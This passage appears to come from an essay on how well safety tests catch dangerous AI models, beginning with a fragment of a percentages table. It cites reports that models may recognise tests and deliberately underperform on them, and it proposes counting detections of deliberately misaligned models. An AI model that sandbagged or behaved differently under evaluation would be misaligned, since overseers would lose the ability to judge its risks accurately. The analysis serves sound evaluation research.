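| 50% | 0.50% |
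| 90% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

To get from 1% to 0.01%, the tests have to catch 99 dangerous models out of 100. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform on them. Both would lower the share that the tests catch. Deliberate underperformance would also weaken the argument from limited abilities, which will hold only until the models improve.

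METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement partly on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

An evaluator could estimate how often its tests miss misalignment by training models to be misaligned on purpose and counting how many the tests catch. To show with 95% confidence that the tests miss fewer than one in a hundred, they would have to catch all of about 300 such models. Even then, planted misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that arises by accident.
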